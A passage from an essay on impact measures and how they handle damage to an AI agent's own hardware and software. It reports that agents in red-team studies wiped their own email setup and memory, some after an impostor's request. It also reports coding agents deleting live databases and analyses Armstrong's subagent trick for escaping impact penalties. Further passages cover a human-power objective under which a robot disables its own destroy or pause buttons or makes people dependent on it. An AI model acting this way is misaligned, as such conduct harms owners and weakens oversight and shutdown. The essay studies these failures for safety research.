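| From 3 to 2 | 0.0045 | £20,000 |
| From 2 to 1 | 0.045 | £20,000 |
| From 1 to 0 | 0.45 | £20,000 |

If the agent destroyed all ten servers in turn, the last one would account for 90% of the total penalty but only 10% of the owner's loss. A swarm can have a similar threshold. If lifting a pallet takes eight robots, a swarm of ten can still lift it after losing two robots but not after losing three.

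The result depends on the auxiliary goals. If the goal were to answer as many requests as possible, and each server handled a tenth of them, each lost server would reduce the ability to meet that goal by 0.05. Relative reachability also penalizes the loss if the states record how many servers work. Suppose nobody makes repairs. An agent with ten working servers can reach all 11 counts, from ten down to zero, by destroying servers. After one loss it can reach only ten, so the penalty is 1/11, or about 0.09. The simplest fix is to list each server as a feature, which gives every loss the same score.

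Redundancy also makes growth harder to detect. Going from nine servers to ten adds less than a billionth to the agent's ability, so a penalty on gains in ability would be tiny even if the agent had copied itself onto somebody else's machine.

### Software agents that disabled their own systems

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had 20 researchers spend two weeks trying to break six language-model agents that had email accounts, a chat service and control of their own files. Each agent used several companies' hardware. It ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that takes up part of a physical server, while its model ran on the model provider's machines and a different company hosted its email.

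One researcher told an agent called Ash a fictional password and later asked it to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher pressed for a solution and twice approved a drastic one, Ash wiped the email setup on its own virtual machine and lost access to its mail. Its owner wrote "You broke my toy" and reinstalled the software by hand. The wipe didn't affect the email company's server, where the email remained.

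Another researcher used the owner's display name and contacted Ash in a new private channel. Ash accepted the false identity and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of past conversations. This did not affect the provider's copy of the model.

In a third case, a researcher whom Ash had named in a public post made it agree to a series of concessions, including removing people's names from its memory files and leaving the chat server. Ash refused to delete the main memory file completely, and it stayed on the server when its owner told it to stay. Removing the names from the files also left copies in the text of its current conversation. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so their cases show that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

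An agent may also fail to recognise which process is its own. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, tried to stop one program on a Windows computer with a command that matched every recent process of two common types, including the one running Copilot. It received only a message that a tool had been interrupted, with no cause given, and it had made the same mistake on an earlier turn. An agent can't predict the impact of its own destruction if it doesn't know that its command will cause it. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Flux made the opposite mistake and, for about six minutes, treated its own chat messages as the work of a second copy of itself.

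Other agents have deleted systems they worked through without harming the machines they ran on. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to rental businesses. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that a single command to the hosting company removed the database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS restored part of the data from another backup, but some of its customers couldn't see recent reservations, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. The earlier calculation for ten servers assumed that they fail independently. If one command can delete all ten copies, it can reduce the agent's ability from 0.5 to 0.

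The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* covers a report that Amazon's coding tool Kiro caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 by deleting the environment it was working on in order to rebuild it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and denied that AI was the cause. If Kiro did delete the environment, an impact measure should count the outage regardless of who set the permissions.

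All of these were failures of software and data, so a measure that listed only physical parts would score each of them 0. The next table assumes a measure that lists software and data but leaves out anything inside the agent's boundary. The "workspace" is the virtual machine or program in which the agent runs.

| What the agent disabled | Boundary around the model | Boundary around the workspace | Boundary around everything it can change |
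|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's email setup | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Ash's memory and settings | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Copilot's own process | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| PocketOS's database and backups | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Amazon's system, if Kiro deleted it | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |

The boundary around the model gives the most sensible scores, because somebody lost time or data in each of these deletions. The widest boundary leaves another company's database out of the score just because the agent had found a key to it. The customers' missing reservations could still count only if the designer had listed them separately.

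An ability measure would register the loss of Ash's email, since Ash could no longer send any. It might barely register the deleted memory files, because the same model could still do most of what it could before, even though the owner had lost the records.

### Building another robot to escape the penalty

A subagent is an agent that another agent builds or starts. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong argued that an agent can use a subagent to escape a penalty tied to its own abilities.

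His example is a gridworld with two buttons. The agent earns its reward when any robot reaches the blue button. The red button serves as the auxiliary goal, so the penalty depends on how quickly the agent could get a robot onto it. An agent that is d steps from the red button has an ability of γᵈ, where γ is the discount per step. It starts eight steps away, and under the inaction baseline it would have stayed there. If the measure penalizes only gains, the penalty at each step is

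max(γᵈ − γ⁸, 0)

A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so an agent that avoids all penalties has to take a detour of 28 turns. But the agent can also build a second robot from parts lying nearby and send it down the short corridor, which takes nine turns. The penalty remains 0 throughout, because the agent itself is still eight steps from the red button.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the subagent takes five turns to build. The reward then arrives after 14 turns and is worth 0.99¹⁴, or about 0.87. With the detour, the reward arrives after 28 turns and is worth 0.99²⁸, or about 0.75, so building the subagent is the better plan.

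This works only if the agent gives up some control over the new robot. If the agent could order the robot onto the red button as the robot passed, it could achieve the auxiliary goal in one turn, and the penalty would rise. Armstrong's agent therefore fixes the robot's program before switching it on and makes the program hard to change.

An obvious fix is to add the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but that requires a way to identify the subagent. Armstrong compares the new robot to a boulder rolling past the red button. Physics determines both paths, through the boulder's momentum and the robot's program, so it is hard to define what the robot "could have done" in a way that doesn't also apply to the boulder.

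A commenter on Armstrong's posts considered another fix, dropping the measure's reference to a particular agent. The measure would then count any increase in how well the goal was being achieved, whoever caused it. This would cover increases caused by the subagent, but also those caused by people, so the agent would have a reason to stop people from getting better at the goal.

An agent can also lower its measured ability without building a subagent, by restricting its own future actions. In Armstrong's example, an agent that blocks its own ability to turn while walking can go down the short corridor without a penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the red button. A physical robot might do this by jamming its steering, damaging its own hardware even though its goal isn't to stop working.

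### Stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker

Armstrong compared what the agent could achieve with what the agent and its subagent could achieve together. Let P(agent) be the best result the agent could get, given the way the subagent will respond to it. Let P(pair) be the best result the two could get if both tried. Whatever the agent can get from the programmed subagent, the pair can get too, so

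P(pair) ≥ P(agent)

This inequality means the pair can't have lost more ability than the agent has, so a penalty that limits the agent's loss also limits the pair's. Limiting the agent's gain doesn't limit the pair's, because the pair may have gained much more than the agent alone. If the baseline ability is 0.5, the agent's own ability is still 0.5, and the pair's is 0.9, then the measured gain is 0 but the real gain is 0.4.

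The limit on losses can even be too strict. In another of Armstrong's gridworlds, the new robot has no legs, so the builder has to hand over its own and can no longer walk to the red button. If the new robot is independent and doesn't go there either, the builder's ability falls from γ¹⁵ to 0 and the builder gets a penalty, even though the two together could still reach the button.

The builder can avoid that penalty by making the new robot obey its orders. The warehouse robot, for example, could strip off its wheels and arm, fit them to another machine and keep only its computer. An ability measure would not penalize this as long as the other machine obeyed and worked just as well, but a list of hardware features would register the missing parts.

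In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong summarised the results for three measures. The table adds his results for the stepwise baseline.

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent without a penalty? | Does this defeat the penalty under the inaction baseline? | Does it under the stepwise baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein's list of up to billions of variables | Yes | No | Yes |
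| Relative reachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Mostly | Yes |

The list of variables still works under the inaction baseline when the agent builds a subagent, because it counts a changed variable whichever of them changed it. Relative reachability still works because it penalizes only losses. Attainable utility penalizes both gains and losses, so it still stops the agent and subagent together from becoming too weak, but not from becoming too strong. Armstrong thought this undermined the purpose of attainable utility much more than that of relative reachability, because attainable utility was meant to limit an agent's power. He also wrote that the opposite results would have been better for low impact.

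The remaining limit is the one that matters for self-destruction, though. Under the inaction baseline, a robot can't avoid the penalty for crippling itself by building a successor that ignores the penalty, because the successor has to preserve what the robot could have achieved.

The stepwise baseline is weaker because the agent can stay idle forever once the subagent is running. The actual world and the baseline are then identical at every step, whatever the subagent does. Only building the subagent could incur a penalty, and the agent can avoid that by programming the subagent to stay still for its first two turns. Simulating later steps with the agent idle makes the penalty harder to avoid completely, because the subagent can't distinguish simulated idleness from real idleness. The measure then behaves much like the inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists.

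### Turner's response

Turner agreed that an agent's measured power can differ from its real power and called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. Turner's gains-only measure was partly an attempt to solve it. When the measure uses separate auxiliary goals, a subagent can keep the agent's ability to achieve those goals steady while pursuing the task. If the measured goal is the task itself, holding down the agent's ability also hinders the task, and Turner asked why the agent would then build the subagent at all.

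Armstrong's answer relies on the comparison with a single idle step. Suppose the warehouse robot needs five turns to build a helper that will do its work. It programs the helper to hold the robot back and wait a turn before starting if finished on turn five, and to start immediately if finished on turn six. The work begins at the same time either way, so continuing to build brings no measured gain over pausing for a turn. Once the helper is running, the robot idles and gets no further penalty.

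Turner largely agreed with the objection and wondered whether another design would remove the incentive. People had called earlier problems with attainable utility fatal, but they turned out to be fixable design choices, so Turner expected the same here. Turner also accepted that this problem had survived all the other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder. The earlier fixes give some reason for optimism, but the design Armstrong criticized still has the loophole.

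### Two robots that each seem to change nothing

Armstrong also noticed that two agents can hide each other's impact even if neither built the other. Suppose a manager tells two robots to throw out 100 old parcels, and either robot would do the whole job if the other stood idle. They throw out 50 each. In the first robot's inaction baseline, the second robot throws out all 100, so the parcels end up in the same place either way and the first robot's measured impact is 0. The second robot's measured impact is 0 for the same reason, so the total is 0 even though the two robots threw out 100 parcels.

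The same reasoning can hide the destruction of hardware. If two agents share a server, and each would wipe it at midnight if the other hadn't, whichever one wipes it has no measured impact, because the server is also blank in that agent's baseline.

An agent could build a backup of itself during one task. If the backup only takes over steps the agent would have carried out anyway, building it may add little impact at the time. On the next task, each can assume the other would do the work in its place and count its own impact as close to 0. A designer could make the agent responsible during the first task for how the backup affects later ones. But an agent that minimizes its impact across tasks may also try to influence people to give it tasks with less impact.

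Measuring machines separately can also exaggerate the damage. Suppose each of the ten servers from the earlier example is its own agent, none of them ever fails by accident, and all ten burn themselves out in the same step. In each server's baseline, that server is idle but intact while the other nine are ruined, so the service could still run. Each server therefore gets a penalty of 0.5, and the penalties add up to 5, although the service has lost only 0.5.

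A joint baseline, in which every machine in the group is idle, corrects both errors. The two robots then have an impact of 100 parcels, and the ten servers have a loss of 0.5. This is practical for machines that a company has registered as a group. It doesn't cover a backup that one of them builds later, unless the measure includes a way to identify the new machine as a member.

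## Can the boundary be avoided by measuring effects on people instead?

A designer can mostly avoid drawing a boundary around the agent by measuring what people can still do. Damage to a robot then counts in proportion to how much people needed the robot, whether or not its parts belong to the agent. But the designer has to model people and their goals, and a robot that people rely on gets a new reason to protect itself.

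### Tasks that may come later

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the question of why side effects matter at all. Their answer is that people may later want something else done in the same place, and a broken vase can't hold flowers. Their method therefore rewards an agent for staying able to carry out an unknown later task:

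r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each task i is to reach one goal state, and F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that goal from s, which is again the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps to the goal. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise.

The factor D happens to solve the earlier problem of agents that gain by ending an episode. If a robot stays forever in a state where β · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ is v, its discounted rewards add up to (1 − γ)(v + γv + γ²v + …) = v. It also gets v if it ends the episode there, so it gains nothing by stopping early.

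This simple version gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it, since a later task might involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets credit for a later task only when both agents have reached the goal, so the exponent in γᴺ becomes the larger of their two step counts. The real agent earns nothing for a task that the reference agent can't complete.

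Suppose the later task is equally likely to be any of the warehouse robot's ten states from the earlier example, and delay hardly matters. The intact robot can reach eight of them and the wrecked one can reach only its own, so self-destruction lowers the reward from 0.8β to 0.1β. The loss of 0.7β matches the earlier relative reachability score, and Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods always give the same incentives in a deterministic world. If a technician was already going to wreck the robot in the same way, the reference robot ends up wrecked too, so self-destruction doesn't lower the reward.

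In the experiments, agents without the extra reward caused one side effect per run in the box-pushing world and two in a world with two boxes and two coins. Rewarding only the ability to return to the starting state didn't help in either world. The future-task reward cut both figures to 0, but without the reference agent it also made agents take sushi off a conveyor belt in every run. Adding the reference agent completely prevented this.

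The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. A neural-network approximation could handle three, but agents using it still caused 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for agents without the extra reward. The agents in these worlds could only move or stand still, so none could break itself.

The method also assumes that the agent itself will do the later tasks, so it uses the robot's ability as a proxy for people's. The score would be the same even if a second robot could put the flowers in the vase.

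### What other agents can expect afterwards

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, score the future of other agents. In their basic setting, one agent acts until it reaches a terminal state, and then the others act. The first agent's reward for its last step is

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward and s′ is the state it leaves behind. V is a value function, which gives the total reward someone can expect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is the probability of that function. The functions can describe several people, or several guesses about one person, whose abilities may be quite different from the agent's. The "caring coefficient" α₁ sets the weight of the agent's own reward, and α₂ sets the weight of everyone else's.

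The warehouse robot can't avoid this score by burning out its computer, because the score includes what happens to others after the robot stops. The state still has to record whether the robot works, but nobody has to decide whether its computer is part of the agent.

The formula rewards help and penalizes harm. A variant that penalizes only harm replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference with agents who take turns playing with a doll. An agent using the first formula leaves the doll closer to most of the others, while an agent using the variant leaves it where it found it, because moving it would make one agent's walk longer.

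In the main experiment, two agents must each make a box in a factory with only one key. The table shows the results when both act at the same time and α₁ is 1.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
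| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, but this saves the second agent 90, so the first agent will return it even if it gives the second agent's points only a small weight. The second agent would presumably lose the same 90 points if the first one melted the key. Similarly, people who need a robot would be worse off if it were destroyed.

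Giving a large weight to another's interests can make an agent intrusive. In another example, an agent that gives a gardener's interests a weight of 10 gives up 50 points to put a fence around the garden, and the fence also forces a third agent to take a longer path.

The formula can also discourage an agent from finishing. If others can expect only negative rewards, the agent is penalized when it reaches a terminal state, so it postpones the penalty by never reaching one. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the agent loses reward at every step, later rewards count in full, and the agent can always reach a terminal state. The idle warehouse robot earns 0 per step, so the proof doesn't cover it.

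*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. It argues that aligning such a system with a diverse public doesn't require it to conform to other people's preferences or social norms.

### How many goals can a person reach?

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI system should maintain and increase human power without guessing what anyone currently wants. They start with a list of goals a person might have. For each goal g, C_g is the probability that the person reaches it, discounted for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

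I = log₂ Σ C_gᶻ

They suggest setting z to 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who can be sure of reaching any of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, while someone with a 50% chance at each has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

Suppose the warehouse owner has a 90% chance of reaching each of four goals with the robot and 45% without it. If the robot destroys itself, the owner loses 2 bits. If an identical robot can take over immediately, the chances stay at 90% and the loss is 0.

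Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power in a way that gives most weight to those who have least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the measure penalizes inequality. With ξ = 1, taking away one person's last bit outweighs any gain to another person who already has one bit. Another formula combines P over time and across uncertain futures.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a test of an earlier version of the measure. A locked door stood between a simulated person and a goal that the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. It had to move because its body was an obstacle for the person, and the measure captured this effect of the hardware without a list of the robot's parts.

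The 2026 paper also analyses a robot that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It leaves the pause button working unless people would press it too often or lose too much while it was paused. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot and 90 without it. The robot then leaves only the pause button working if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11 and the chance of destruction isn't negligible.

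That limit looks too high. The paper's definitions put the number of bits in an exponent, as in 2^(−100), but its calculation raises the number of bits itself to a power. With both inequality parameters set to 1, following the definitions lowers the limit to about 1 in 1,000. This makes sense because losing ten bits leaves about a thousandth of one's effective options. A very useful robot would therefore disable its pause button unless people hardly ever pressed it.

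Nayebi ranks the score for the off switch above the score for usefulness, whereas a measure of human power lets an agent trade one against the other. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to protect its own existence and functionality, so it again has an incentive to protect itself, even though nobody listed its hardware as part of the environment.

### A spare robot, the only robot and an unwanted one

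The table compares what happens if three otherwise identical warehouse robots burn themselves out without damaging anything else.

| Situation | Future tasks | Others' expected returns | Human power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spare robot stands ready | Large loss, because this robot can do nothing more | Small loss, since the owner has no backup and has to remove the wreck | Small loss |
| It is the only robot | The same large loss | Large loss for everyone who relied on it | Large loss, especially for people with few other options |
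| Its owner wants it scrapped | No loss if somebody was about to scrap it, otherwise a large one | No loss, or even a gain, if the value functions include the owner's wish | Possible loss, because scrapping it is only one of the owner's possible goals |

The two measures of effects on others distinguish the spare robot from the only one, which no list of hardware parts could do. They disagree about the unwanted robot because one uses what people probably want and the other uses what they might want. The owner's wish to scrap a robot doesn't justify every way of doing it. If a measure leaves out the neighbours' interests, it could give a battery fire that poisons the air next door the same score as a quiet burnout.

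### Whose interests count?

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) show what can happen to people whom the measure leaves out. They trained assistants to help one simulated user while a bystander pursued their own goals in the same small grid. They then measured the bystander's empowerment, which is how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next, and compared it with the bystander's empowerment when the assistant acted at random.

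Across 400 random layouts, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of cases, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. The highest figure came from assistants that tried to serve the user's inferred goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run. A wrecked robot would obstruct a neighbour's loading bay in the same way, and a measure covering only effects on the robot's owner would not count that effect.

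Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the two people's empowerment together. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. They note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize.

Measuring effects on people brings back the value judgements that impact measures were meant to avoid. But in a 2021 interview with AXRP, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be useful without any information about human values. Krakovna cited Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special to somebody. Krakovna suggested that keeping such preferences in a separate impact term might make the agent's reward easier to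 interpret.

Measuring effects on people still requires information beyond a list of features. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that when there are several agents, designers need to know how each agent's actions affect the others' behaviour and rewards. Alamdari and colleagues don't propose a way to obtain realistic value functions, and they acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

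Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing people's actual goals, but a designer still has to list the possible ones. Suppose the owner has two goals, reading in the office and shipping a parcel, and can be sure of achieving each while the robot works. Without the robot, only reading remains, so the owner's power falls from 1 bit to 0. If the designer lists shipping to each of eight cities as a separate goal, the loss becomes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, although nothing in the warehouse has changed. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state a goal, but the designer then faces the same choice when deciding how to describe the states.

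### A robot that makes itself necessary

A measure that rewards human ability can reward a robot for making people dependent on it. Suppose the owner can fulfil 80% of orders with the robot and 70% without it. The robot could rearrange the shelves so that only it can find anything, leaving the owner able to fulfil 90% of orders with the robot but only 10% without it. The measure counts this change as an improvement as long as the robot works. But the change also makes the robot's self-destruction or shutdown much more harmful.

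Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might fail at any step. If q is the assumed chance that the robot isn't working, the old arrangement fulfils 0.8 − 0.1q of the orders and the new one 0.9 − 0.8q. The old arrangement is better once q exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. If the robot really fails only 1% of the time, the designer has to exaggerate the risk considerably. Alamdari and colleagues' harm-only variant doesn't reward the extra 10 percentage points, so it removes this particular incentive to rearrange the shelves.

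Existing AI assistants show some evidence of a related problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds that severe disempowerment occurs in only a small share of real conversations, but that assistants are used so widely that thousands of potentially disempowering interactions still happen each day. It warns that systems optimized for short-term user satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment. An impact measure could have the same bias toward short-term satisfaction if its designer estimated value functions from satisfaction ratings.

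### Hardware as the owner's property

A simpler way to avoid the boundary is to treat the hardware as somebody's property. The designer lists the robot's parts from the owner's asset register, gives each a replacement cost, and penalizes the robot once for any damage it causes without permission. The penalty for a burnt-out computer is the same whether the computer counts as part of the agent or the environment, because someone owns it either way.

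Authorized shutdown has to stay exempt from the penalty, so the designer shouldn't count lost working time as damage. The exemption should also cover anything else authorized people do to the hardware, such as removing a battery for recycling, so that the robot can't lower its penalty by stopping them.

If the robot is worth £30,000, destroying itself without permission counts as a £30,000 loss, whether it is a spare or the only one. Scrapping itself on the owner's orders counts as no loss. If a hospital depends on its only robot, £30,000 is too low, so the designer has to list the robot's service to the hospital separately. The designer also has to allow for ordinary wear, or the robot will avoid work.

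The weakest part of this approach is its reliance on permission. A robot that can avoid a penalty by getting approval has a reason to mislead the person who gives it. Impostors are another risk, as the earlier case of the software agent Ash showed.

### Asking before changing something

The designer can also leave some of these decisions to a supervisor. Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent may change some features freely and uses a rule to choose which others to ask the supervisor about. The rule is based on minimax regret, which means minimizing the worst possible shortfall.

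For example, suppose the warehouse robot can deliver a parcel in three ways. Ramming the shelf is worth 10 but breaks its arm, crossing wet paint is worth 8 but marks the floor, and a slow route is worth 3 and changes nothing. The robot has time to ask the supervisor about one side effect. If it asks about the floor and the answer is no, it takes the slow route, and it falls short by 10 − 3 = 7 if the supervisor would have accepted a broken arm. If it asks about the arm and the answer is no, it falls short by at most 8 − 3 = 5, so it should ask about the arm.

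The robot needs only a rule against breaking the arm without asking its supervisor, whether or not the arm is part of the robot. But it can ask only about features on its list. If no feature records the condition of the computer, the robot could overheat it without asking. The supervisor also has to understand what the robot is proposing.

Krakovna and colleagues mention another method, which infers people's preferences from the starting state by assuming they have already arranged things as they like. A robot that starts with a working arm could infer that somebody probably wants the arm to work. Both methods still need the designer to supply the features.

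A robot guided by a measure of human power can also end up asking before it acts. Heitzig and Potham calculate that it should ask for confirmation once before carrying out an order if the person makes mistakes 10% of the time and is fairly patient. That would be sensible when the order is for the robot to scrap itself, since the owner can't reverse it afterwards.
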